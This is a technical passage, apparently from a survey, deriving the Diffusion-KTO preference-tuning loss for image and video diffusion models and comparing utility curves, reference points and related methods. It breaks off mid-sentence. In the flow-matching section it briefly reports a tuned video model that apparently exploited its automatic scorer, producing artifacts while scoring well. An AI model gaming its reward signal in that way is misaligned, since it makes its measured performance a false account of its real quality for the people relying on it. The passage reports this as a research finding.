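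The second change is to take $x_0$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ instead of generating it. Adding noise to a dataset image gives $x_t$, and the loss is applied to the step from $x_t$ back towards that image. Diffusion-DPO does this, whereas D3PO generates new images with the current model and trains on the steps it took. Using dataset images takes much less compute and lets the model learn from existing labels. However, the model may rarely produce such noisy images itself, and it gets no feedback on mistakes that appear during training.

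People's opinions enter in the last formula, through a sign $w(x_0)$ that is $+1$ for a liked image and $-1$ for a disliked one:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim \mathcal{D},\;t}\left[U\!\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} - z_0\right)\right)\right]$$

This is the Diffusion-KTO objective. The expression inside $U$ is the margin for one denoising step. As in D3PO, each step sampled during training gets the finished image's label.

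The loss applies the curve to each denoising step separately, so it is not quite KTO for images. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) approximates the log-ratio for a whole image by the expected improvement in denoising error over the reference model. KTO would apply the curve to an average like this. Suppose the reference point is zero and a liked image has a reward of 4 at one step and −2 at another. Applying the curve to the average reward of 1 gives a utility of $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Applying it to each step first gives utilities of about 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55.

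Diffusion-DPO has the same discrepancy, but its loss function is convex, so Jensen's inequality guarantees that the step-by-step loss is an upper bound on the intended loss. Diffusion-KTO has no such guarantee because the logistic function is neither convex nor concave. It is therefore best understood as a new objective modelled on KTO, and it has to be justified mainly by experiments.

### From step probabilities to denoising errors

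Li and colleagues stop at the ratio of step probabilities. To compute it, recall that each model's step is Gaussian. The two Gaussians have the same variance, $s_t^2$, and differ only in their centres, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The log-probability of a point falls with its squared distance from the centre, and the other terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} = \frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}$$

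With $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, the trained model's centre is

$$\mu_\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right)$$

and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the same with $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$. During training we know the clean image and the noise $\epsilon$ that we added to it. Putting this true noise into the formula gives the correct centre for the step back. The target $x_{t-1}$ is that centre plus some fresh random noise, whose effect on the log-ratio averages to zero.

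Subtracting one centre from another removes $x_t$ and leaves only the difference between two noise terms. The average log-ratio is therefore

$$\frac{k_t}{2}\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\Big), \qquad k_t = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{s_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

The expression in brackets is the reference model's denoising error minus the trained model's, or $-d(x_t)$ in the notation used earlier for Diffusion-DPO.

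The usual last step is to drop $k_t$. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the log-ratio in Diffusion-DPO to half the difference in errors, and *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) approximates a similar time-dependent factor as 1. But $k_t$ varies a lot. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and $s_t^2 = 1-\alpha_t$, it is 1 at the first step, about 0.02 at step 100, and between 0.01 and 0.02 after that. Its typical size does not matter, because $\beta$ can absorb a constant factor. However, treating $k_t$ as constant removes the much greater weight that the exact formula puts on nearly clean images. Ho and colleagues likewise treated the step weights as constant in ordinary diffusion training.

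The implicit reward for one step and the loss are then

$$\hat r = \frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2\Big), \qquad L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\sigma\big(w(x_0)\,(\hat r - z_0)\big)\big]$$

Apart from a constant and the weights on the two labels, this is the KTO loss with denoising errors in place of log-probabilities. If $m$ is the margin and we hold $z_0$ fixed, the gradient for one image is

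$$\nabla_\theta L = w(x_0)\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

For a liked image, the gradient is that of ordinary denoising training multiplied by a weight. The update is therefore a form of supervised fine-tuning that shrinks toward zero once the image is well inside the flat part of the loss curve. For a disliked image, the sign is reversed, so the model learns to denoise the image worse.

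### A worked example

Suppose that on a noisy image, the mean denoising errors over all the values in the compressed image are 0.1500 for the reference model and 0.1496 for the trained model. Let $\beta = 5{,}000$, so the coefficient $\beta/2$ is 2,500, and let the reference point be 0.4.

| | Liked image | Disliked image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference error minus trained error | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Implicit reward (× 2,500) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
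| Margin | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 |
| Utility | σ(0.6) ≈ 0.646 | σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.354 |

Training will push the error below 0.1496 if the image is liked and above it if the image is disliked. In the disliked case, raising the error back to 0.1500 would bring the implicit reward to 0, the margin to 0.4 and the utility to about 0.60.

The changes in error are tiny. An improvement of about a quarter of a percent produces a reward of 1, and at an improvement of 1.7% the liked image would have a margin of 6, where the curve is almost flat. The error itself varies far more between steps, because noise is easy to predict in an image that is nearly all noise and hard in one that is nearly clean. Both models must therefore be given the same image with the same noise at the same step.

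The size of $\beta$ depends on whether one averages or sums the squared errors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses an image to 16,384 numbers, so a $\beta$ of 5,000 with averages is equivalent to about 0.31 with sums. Li and colleagues don't say which they used, but their value only makes sense with averages. With sums, the reward in the example would be 16,384 instead of 1, and almost any change to the model would put every image on the flat part of the curve. For the same reason, one can't directly compare their $\beta$ with the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used for D3PO, which works with Gaussian log-probabilities.

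The same arithmetic shows how the loss handles a known weakness of Diffusion-DPO, whose own loss can fall while the model gets worse on both images in a pair. Fu and colleagues found that this tended to happen when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that it could make image quality worse.

Suppose the trained and reference models start out identical, and training then raises the error on a liked image by 0.0004 and on a disliked one by 0.0012. Their rewards are now −1 and −3. Diffusion-DPO uses only the gap of 2, so its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. In Diffusion-KTO, with a reference point of 0, the liked image's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and the disliked image's rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If the two kinds of image are equally common, average utility rises to 0.61, so this change still lowers the loss. But Li and colleagues drew liked images 80% of the time, which makes average utility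 fall to 0.41. Separate scoring is therefore not enough to prevent the problem, and the protection in this example comes from giving liked images more weight.

### The training loop

With the algebra above filled in, each iteration of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their prompts and labels, choosing a liked image with probability 0.8 and a disliked one with probability 0.2.
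2. Compress each image with the autoencoder, pick a random step $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them to get $x_t$.
3. Run the trained model and the reference model on the same $x_t$, prompt and step, and compute both denoising errors.
4. Subtract the trained model's error from the reference model's and multiply by $\beta/2$ to get the implicit reward.
5. Estimate the reference point from a batch of unrelated examples and subtract it.
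6. Reverse the sign for disliked images and apply the logistic function to get each image's utility.
7. Change the trained model's weights in the direction that raises the average utility.

Each example needs one pass through each model, and only the pass through the trained model needs gradients. No step requires generating an image or comparing two images.

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way on Pick-a-Pic version 2, with these settings:

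| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 4 NVIDIA A6000 GPUs |
| Batch size | 2 images per GPU |
| Optimizer | Adam |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁷, after 1,000 warm-up steps |
| Iterations | 10,000 |
| β | 5,000 |

At eight images per iteration, training made 80,000 draws in total, assuming each update used a single batch (the researchers do not mention combining several). The training set had about 928,000 labelled images, so the model was trained on fewer than a tenth of them. The researchers used the same settings for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

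They chose $\beta$ by trying values between 2,000 and 5,000 and measuring the average PickScore on the 3,500 prompts they took from HPS v2. The score rose with $\beta$ by smaller and smaller amounts. They put the best value at around 5,000, but this was the largest they tried, so a higher value might have done slightly better. Wallace and colleagues found that the same range worked for Diffusion-DPO, which is not surprising, since both losses multiply the same differences in denoising error by $\beta$.

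### Models that predict a velocity

Many recent image and video models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. The time $t$ now runs from 0 to 1, and the noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image and pure noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

The velocity $v$ is the direction from the image to the noise. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it from $x_t$, and generation follows the predicted velocity backwards from pure noise.

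This process normally adds no fresh noise along the way. Each step then has only one possible outcome, so there are no Gaussian step probabilities to compare and the derivation above does not apply directly. Researchers rely instead on the more general link between a model's error and the probability it gives an image. *GenRM-Flow* (2026), for example, uses the negative velocity error as a stand-in for the log-probability, up to a weight that depends on $t$. The implicit reward becomes

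$$\hat r = \frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert v - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert v - v_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\Big)$$

and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

However, velocity errors and noise errors are on different scales. Rearranging the two definitions gives $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$, so for the same prediction the squared noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error, or 0.01 times at $t = 0.9$. A literal translation of the loss for noise-predicting models would therefore multiply $\beta$ by $(1-t)^2$, which would let the model drift much further from the reference model at high noise levels.

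*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) tests both versions with a pairwise loss, Flow-DPO, on a video model. On one set of prompts, an automatic scorer judged that the tuned model's videos matched the text better than the original model's in 68.3% of comparisons with a constant $\beta$, but in only 28.1% with the $(1-t)^2$ factor. The version with the factor did better on motion quality (91.2% against 81.0%), but its videos had visual artifacts. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the scorer, and they adopted a constant $\beta$. The same scorer had labelled the training pairs, so its percentages probably overstate how well both versions did. Still, the result is a reason to use a constant $\beta$ with KTO too, since the same velocity errors enter its loss.

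The right size of $\beta$ also varies from task to task. VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), the documentation for a training framework, gives the pairwise loss with the same velocity errors and a default $\beta$ of 2,000. Its example recipe for training Qwen-Image with a reward for readable text in images sets $\beta$ to 100.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used KTO itself on a flow-matching model in *CogPortrait*, a system that animates a portrait photograph with close control of the eyes and head, so that the person can look drowsy or deep in thought. They built it by first fine-tuning the video model Wan2.2 on talking faces. The model still had trouble with rare movements, such as raising one eyebrow or turning the head a long way, so they added a KTO stage to correct this.

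In this stage, the desirable examples were real videos of the difficult movements, and the undesirable ones were the model's own failed attempts, in which it had moved the face incorrectly or changed the person's appearance, so the labels did not reflect taste. The real videos covered four categories, with 350 training clips each: large head movements, asymmetric eyebrows, erratic gaze and rapid blinking. Feng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and a $\beta$ of 625, and trained for two GPU-days on H200s. They define the implicit reward as a log-ratio and do not write out its velocity form. If they used the formula above with averaged errors, a reward of 1 would require an improvement of 0.0032 in the velocity error.

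They then compared the system with and without the KTO stage on the difficult cases in their own benchmark:

| Measure | Without KTO stage | With KTO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facial muscles activated (higher is better) | 0.8465 | 0.9121 |
| Match to the real movement over time (higher is better) | 0.7235 | 0.8238 |
| Similarity to the person in the photograph (higher is better) | 0.9089 | 0.9394 |
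| Error in the position of eye landmarks (lower is better) | 0.0377 | 0.0311 |

All four measures improved, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KTO loss. The KTO stage also added new real clips of exactly these movements and combined the KTO loss with the ordinary flow-matching loss at equal weight. Training on the new clips with the flow-matching loss alone might have produced much of the gain, but Feng and colleagues do not report such a run. The task also did not strictly need a single-label loss. The model made its failed attempts from the same photographs, audio and facial movements as the real videos, so the researchers could have paired the two and used a pairwise loss.

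## The shape of the utility function

The Diffusion-KTO objective works with any utility function that rises with the margin. Li and colleagues were unsure which assumptions about human behaviour carry over to images, and different people may have different utility functions, so they tried three:

- $\log\sigma(m)$ is concave, meaning that its slope falls as the margin rises. DPO applies the same curve to the gap between two images.
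- $\sigma(m)$ is the S-shaped curve from KTO, which flattens at both ends.
- $-\log\sigma(-m)$ is convex, meaning that its slope rises with the margin. The exponential function is a more typical convex curve, but it grows so fast for positive margins that it is hard to train with.

### Which images drive training

Only the slope of the curve affects training, because it sets how strongly an image changes the model.

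| Curve | Slope | At −4 | At 0 | At 4 | Images with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\sigma(m)$ | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | Those the model gets wrong |
| $\sigma(m)$ | $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 | Those near the reference point |
| $-\log\sigma(-m)$ | $\sigma(m)$ | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 | Those the model already gets right |

A margin of −4 means that training has made a liked image much less probable or a disliked image much more probable. With $\beta = 5{,}000$ and a reference point of 0, a change of only 0.0016 in the mean denoising error produces this margin.

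Li and colleagues confusingly call any concave curve "loss-averse", but elsewhere in the paper they call the same curve "risk-averse", the economists' term. Someone with a concave utility function prefers a certain \$50 to an even chance of \$100 or nothing, because the second \$50 adds less utility than the first. Loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, is a separate property. Ethayarajh and colleagues link it to the steepness of prospect theory's value function, and risk aversion to the curvature.

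The function $\log\sigma$ is both risk-averse and loss-averse. Compared with its value at a margin of 0, it is about 3.3 lower at −4 but only about 0.7 higher at 4. The S-shaped curve, which Li and colleagues name after Kahneman and Tversky, has no loss aversion, because it falls and rises by the same 0.48 at those margins.

### Experiments with the curves

Li and colleagues first compared the curves on points in a plane instead of images. They pretrained small diffusion models on a cluster centred at (0.5, 0.8) with variance 0.04, then fine-tuned them on liked points centred at (0.3, 0.8) and disliked points centred at (0.3, 0.6), both with variance 0.01. They drew 3,500 samples from each tuned model.

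With the concave curve, the model avoided the disliked points so strongly that its samples strayed from the liked cluster too. The convex curve gave roughly the same result as SFT, with many samples in the liked cluster but some among the disliked points. The S-shaped curve gave the best balance between staying in the liked cluster and avoiding the disliked points.

The liked and disliked clusters overlap because their centres are only two standard deviations apart. This overlap may explain why the concave curve overshot. It is hard to make disliked points near the liked cluster less probable without doing the same to liked points, so these disliked points tend to keep low margins, where the concave curve is steepest.

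Li and colleagues also tried the three curves on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same PickScore test they used to choose $\beta$. The S-shaped curve scored highest. But they do not mention retuning $\beta$ or the learning rate for each curve, and the best $\beta$ for one curve may not suit another. This is modest evidence for the S shape, and they call the choice of utility function an open question.

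Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They trained the Zephyr model for one pass over UltraFeedback, replacing KTO's S-shaped curve with $\log\sigma$ or a straight line. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Loss | BBH | GSM8K | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
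|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, S-shaped curve | 52.6 | 53.5 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, concave curve | 43.2 | 42.5 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight line | 6.1 | 42.0 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 7.8 |

Replacing the S-shaped curve with a concave one lowered scores by 9.4 points on BBH and 11.0 on GSM8K, and replacing it with a straight line made BBH performance collapse. However, both alternatives did better than the S-shaped curve on TydiQA.

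KTO with the concave curve scored within 2.5 points of DPO on every benchmark. This suggests that KTO's advantage for this model came mostly from the shape of the curve, not from judging answers one at a time.

The straight line probably failed because it never flattens. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the S shape but cut $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes the curve nearly straight over a range ten times as wide, the model still scored 49.8 on BBH and 54.0 on GSM8K. A wider, nearly straight middle therefore did little harm as long as the curve eventually levelled off.

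### Mislabelled examples

Proposition 4.1 in the KTO paper shows that, with the S-shaped curve, an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its margin goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded.

The condition does not strictly hold for diffusion models, because the gradient of the denoising error with respect to the predicted noise grows with the square root of the error. But the utility function's slope shrinks exponentially, so the conclusion still holds if the network's sensitivity to its weights stays bounded.

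Suppose someone accidentally marks a mangled portrait as liked. At the start of training, the trained and reference models are identical and every margin is 0, so this image has as much influence as any other. As the model learns from correctly labelled images to avoid mangled faces, the mislabelled image's margin falls. When it reaches −4, the slope of the S-shaped curve is 7% of its starting value, while the slope of the concave curve has nearly doubled. The S-shaped curve therefore protects against mislabelled images only later in training, and only if most of the other labels are right.

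The convex curve also limits the effect of mislabelled images, since its slope at −4 is under 4% of its starting value. Its weakness is that it is steepest at the high end, so training continues to have the most effect on images the model already handles well.

The drawback of saturation is that correct but unusual labels also lose their influence. If a user likes charcoal drawings with deliberately distorted faces, and most other labels teach the model to avoid distortion, the margins of these drawings will fall just as the mangled portrait's does, and the loss does not distinguish between the two cases.

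Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting. If the reference point is 0, halving $\beta$ would move an image from a margin of −4 to −2 and raise the slope from 0.018 to 0.105. For Diffusion-KTO, though, lowering $\beta$ from 5,000 reduced the average PickScore. But an average over many prompts may not show whether the model has learned rare tastes.

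### Contradictory labels

Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper is the general form of the earlier example in which 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. It assumes that A and B are the only possible outputs for the prompt. If a share $p$ of the comparisons, more than half, favours A, but the reference model favours B strongly enough that

$$p^{1/\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}(A\mid c) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}(B\mid c)$$

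then the best DPO model still produces B more often. A KTO update moves towards A, provided that likes and dislikes have equal weight and the reference point stays fixed during the update.

The result depends on the symmetry of the S-shaped curve. Suppose a share $p$ of raters like an image whose implicit reward is $r$, and let the reference point be 0. The likes push $r$ up and the dislikes push it down, with a net force of

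$$p\,U'(r) - (1-p)\,U'(-r)$$

where $U'$ is the slope of the utility function. If 60% of raters like the image, the three curves behave quite differently:

- With $\sigma$, the slopes at $r$ and $-r$ are equal, so the net force is always upwards. The reward keeps rising, though ever more slowly.
- With $\log\sigma$, the forces balance at $r = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ and training stops there.
- With $-\log\sigma(-m)$, the forces balance at $r \approx -0.41$, but this balance is unstable. The reward rises indefinitely from any higher starting point and falls indefinitely from any lower one, even though most raters like the image.

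With the S-shaped curve, the model therefore follows the majority's preference entirely, while with the concave curve it settles at a level that reflects how divided people are. The S-shaped curve is better if the minority labels are mistakes, but the concave curve may be preferable if people's tastes differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more uniform.

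The theorem does not apply directly to Diffusion-KTO as Li and colleagues trained it. They gave each image a single label, so disagreement could appear only between similar images. They also drew each liked image about 12 times as often as each disliked one, which breaks the equal-weight condition. With weights this unequal, training could make a type of image more probable even if most of its examples were disliked.

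### Pushing disliked images away

The denoising error on a liked image cannot fall below zero, but the error on a disliked image can rise without limit. A loss that rewards higher error on disliked images can therefore keep falling while the model gets no better at producing liked ones. *PrefPI* (2026) describes this failure in Diffusion-DPO and adds a safeguard to its own version to stop the error from rising indefinitely. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) derives the gradient of a plain squared-error term that pushes the model's prediction away from a disliked target. The push grows in proportion to the distance between the prediction and that target, so it eventually overwhelms the pull towards liked images. To prevent this, the paper rescales the push to the same size as the pull.

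A label also covers a whole image, including the parts that have nothing wrong with them. *DenseDPO* (2025) blurred the centres of 5,195 real photographs and compared the denoising errors on the blurred and original versions, using the same noise. The error was higher on the blurred version even in the unblurred areas, and the difference grew as the blur got stronger. Training the model away from the blurred version could therefore make it unlearn correct predictions for the intact areas. The test used pairs, but training on a "dislike" for a single image also raises the error over the whole image.

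Fu and colleagues give the most detailed account of how Diffusion-DPO can make a model worse on both images in a pair. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between its errors on the two images kept growing in the intended direction, but the images it generated became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts.

They explain this by the overlap between the two images' gradients. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the error on the preferred image, $g_l$ the gradient of the error on the rejected one, and $\eta$ the step size. A small training step that lowers the first error and raises the second changes the error on the preferred image by about

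$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

If the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ between the preferred and rejected images' gradients is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the training step makes the preferred image worse. Diffusion-SDPO shrinks the rejected image's gradient enough to prevent this, at least for small steps. On HPS v2 prompts, it raised the Diffusion-DPO model's mean ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62.

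The effect was larger on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Diffusion-DPO reduced the model's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, from 0.66 to 0.23. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 100 avoided the collapse but left the model almost unchanged. With the safeguard and the original learning rate, the score rose to 0.71.

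### Whether saturation prevents the damage

Diffusion-DPO's curve also flattens, but this does not solve the problem because, as Fu and colleagues point out, its logistic factor multiplies both gradients by the same number. That changes the size of the step but not its direction. Single-label losses give each image its own slope. In the earlier example, training has made the model worse on both images, with implicit rewards of −1 for the liked one and −3 for the disliked one. If the reference point is 0, the margins are −1 and 3.

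| Loss | Weight on improving the liked image | Weight on worsening the disliked image |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Single-label, concave curve | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Single-label, S-shaped curve | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Single-label, convex curve | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The S-shaped curve now puts over four times as much weight on repairing the liked image as on pushing the disliked one further away. It also softly limits how far the push goes. With $\beta = 5{,}000$, the slope for a disliked image falls to 7% of its starting value once the error has risen by 0.0016. The convex curve has no such limit and would make the damage worse.

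However, saturation at the low end gives little weight to liked images that are already badly damaged. If the liked image's margin fell to −5, the S-shaped curve would give it a weight of only 0.007, less than the disliked image's 0.05, whereas the concave curve would give it 0.99. Separate slopes also do not stop gradients from overlapping, since all images share the same network. Saturation should therefore reduce the kind of damage that Fu and colleagues found, but it cannot rule it out. They tracked errors for three pairwise methods but not for Diffusion-KTO, so whether its liked images also get worse during training remains untested.

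### The case against early saturation

*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual loss makes a model stop learning too soon. It holds that a language model can stop once it clearly ranks the better answer higher, but an image model needs many small updates to refine details. The paper replaces DPO's logistic weighting with a "linear utility", which sounds like the straight line that failed in the KTO experiments.

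Linear-DPO uses "utility" in a different sense, to mean the weight on the gradient, which corresponds to the slope of the utility function. If $m$ is the gap between the two images' implicit rewards, DPO's weight is $\sigma(-m)$. Linear-DPO's weight is $0.5 - 0.2m$, with a minimum of 0.01 and a maximum of 1.

| Gap $m$ | −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO weight | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
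| Linear-DPO weight | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A utility curve with Linear-DPO's slope is concave and almost flat above a gap of 2.5, so Linear-DPO still saturates at large gaps and adds only a small minimum weight. Raising this minimum well above 0.01 made the results worse.

Two other changes delay saturation more. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li, Xu and colleagues multiply the differences in denoising error by 250, compared with the 2,500 they give as an example for existing methods, so the errors must change ten times as much to reach the flat part of the utility function. They also let the reference model slowly follow the trained one, which shrinks the differences between the two models' errors and lets saturated examples affect training again. Updating the reference model too quickly hurt performance.

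The paper also compares the three functions from Diffusion-KTO with the linear function. The linear function scored highest, followed by $\sigma$. Li, Xu and colleagues regard this as consistent with the earlier result. But they used the functions as gradient weights, and a weight of $\sigma$ corresponds to the concave curve $\log\sigma$, not the S-shaped one. Their test therefore neither supports nor contradicts the ranking that Li and colleagues found.

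Linear-DPO and KTO differ mainly in how they treat examples that the model gets badly wrong. Linear-DPO gives them full weight, whereas KTO largely ignores them because they may be mislabelled. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the Linear-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a mean PickScore of 0.2177, compared with 0.2136 for Diffusion-KTO. This is some evidence against ignoring such examples, but Linear-DPO also used pairs, a moving reference model and a learning rate 50 times higher. Neither paper isolates the effect of the utility function's shape, which would require training with both slopes on the same single-label data and tuning $\beta$ separately for each.

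## The reference point: what a single image is judged against

Two images for the same prompt share the unknown constant $\beta\log Z(c)$, so it cancels in a pairwise loss. A loss for single images needs a substitute for it. KTO uses an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model. Later methods use the average implicit reward in a batch, the midpoint between liked and disliked examples, or a cut-off on ratings. Each substitute is a single number shared across many prompts, even though the constant varies by prompt.

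### The ideal baseline

Ideal tuning raises an image's probability only if its reward is above $b(c) = \beta\log Z(c)$, which Bai and colleagues call the oracle baseline. They also prove that the ratio of the image's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the reference model always rises with its reward. This needs a proof because the image's reward contributes to $Z(c)$, so a higher reward also slightly raises the baseline.

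Writing out $Z(c)$ shows what kind of baseline this is:

$$b(c) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}\big]$$

The baseline is an average of the rewards of the reference model's images, with extra weight on the highest rewards. Suppose half of the images for a prompt have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 3. The baseline is 2.05 if $\beta = 10$, 2.43 if $\beta = 1$ and 2.93 if $\beta = 0.1$. An image with a reward of 2.2 would be above the plain average of 2, but with $\beta = 1$ it is below the baseline, so it should become less probable as probability moves to better images.

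The ideal model's implicit reward is $r - b(c)$, so it is already measured from the baseline. The label is not, because a person who clicks "like" is applying a standard of their own. Suppose they like an image with probability $\sigma(r - s)$, where $s$ is their standard. Replacing $r$ with $\hat r + b(c)$ gives

$$P(\text{like}) = \sigma\big(\hat r - [\,s - b(c)\,]\big)$$

Under this assumption, the right reference point is $s - b(c)$. For someone with a standard of 5, it is −2 for an easy prompt with a baseline of 7, and 2 for a hard prompt with a baseline of 3.

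KTO's definition, $z_0(c) = \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\Vert p_{\text{ref}})$, is a special case. For the ideal model, it equals the average reward of the model's own outputs minus $b(c)$. It is therefore the right reference point if people judge each image against the average quality of what the tuned model produces for that prompt. People would then have to expect less from hard prompts, lowering their standard by as much as the model's average quality drops. Ethayarajh and colleagues make a similar assumption, that people judge an answer in relation to all possible outputs.

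### How KTO estimates its reference point

To avoid generating new answers throughout training, KTO reuses the answers in the current batch, but matches each prompt with the answer to the next one, and the last prompt with the first answer. For a batch of $m$ examples, and with $\beta$ included as in the margin used here, the estimate is

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid c_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid c_i)}\right)$$

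Each prompt's own answer would be a poor choice for estimating the reference point, because the dataset often includes that answer as a good or bad example. Training pushes hard on such answers, so their log-ratios are unusually large. The mismatched pairs avoid this problem but require an extra pass through the models.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The divergence is an average over the trained model's own answers to a prompt, but the mismatched answers come from a dataset and were written for other prompts. The average log-ratio can therefore be negative, even though the true divergence never is. For example, if the answers were typical of the reference model, the average would be $-D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\Vert p_\theta)$, which is never positive. Clamping the estimate at zero prevents negative values and reduces the variance, but adds its own upward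 bias.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* defends the bias in its reference point by arguing that people's own reference points are biased too, since people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. But there is no reason for the two biases to match, because the person who labelled an answer never saw the other answers in its training batch.

Because training does not send gradients through $\hat z_0$, the reference point affects only how strongly each example counts. Suppose it is 0.28 when it should be 0. A liked answer with an implicit reward of 2 then has a margin of 1.72 instead of 2, and the slope of the S-shaped curve rises from 0.105 to 0.129. A disliked answer with an implicit reward of −2 has a margin of 2.28 instead of 2, and its slope falls from 0.105 to 0.084. If the reference point is too high, liked examples keep influencing training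 for longer and disliked ones lose influence sooner. The effect is tiny near the centre of the curve, where training starts.

The reference point can sometimes be set to zero. If developers first fine-tune a model on the liked answers and then use it as the reference model for KTO on the same data, the estimated divergence quickly approaches zero. This happens because the model already gives the liked answers high probability, and the probability it takes away from disliked ones tends to spread thinly over many others. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting $\hat z_0 = 0$ in this case to save computation, but consider the estimate necessary if there was no earlier fine-tuning or if it used different data. Hugging Face also offers a loss without the estimate in its software, and recommends it when the liked answers are better than the model's usual output.

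To test the reference point, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it and trained the Zephyr model again on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 58.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |

Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH but barely changed its scores on the other two tests. Without it, KTO still scored well above DPO on GSM8K and BBH. Changing the S-shaped curve to a concave one hurt performance far more, so for this model the curve mattered more than the reference point.

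### The estimate in Diffusion-KTO

Li and colleagues define the reference point for images as $\beta$ times the divergence between the two models' denoising steps. They estimate it from a batch of unrelated pairs, as KTO does, and clamp it at zero. Each pair consists of a noisy image and a denoising step from it, so it gives the log-ratio for only one randomly chosen step.

Li and colleagues used very small batches, with two images on each of four GPUs. Two is the smallest batch that allows any mismatching. For language models, Hugging Face advises at least four examples per step and warns that accumulating small batches over several steps does not make up for their size. Li and colleagues do not say whether they pooled the estimate across GPUs, which would have based it on eight images.

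With so few examples, the clamp adds a noticeable bias. Suppose the true average is zero and the implicit rewards of the unrelated pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The clamp raises the negative half of the estimates to zero and leaves the positive half unchanged, so the average estimate is about $0.4/\sqrt m$. That is 0.28 for a batch of two, 0.14 for eight and 0.07 for 32. The first figure is the error in the example above, so the bias alone would change training only modestly. Individual estimates would vary much more, from zero to above 1.

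The printed formula has a bigger problem. It gives the estimate as

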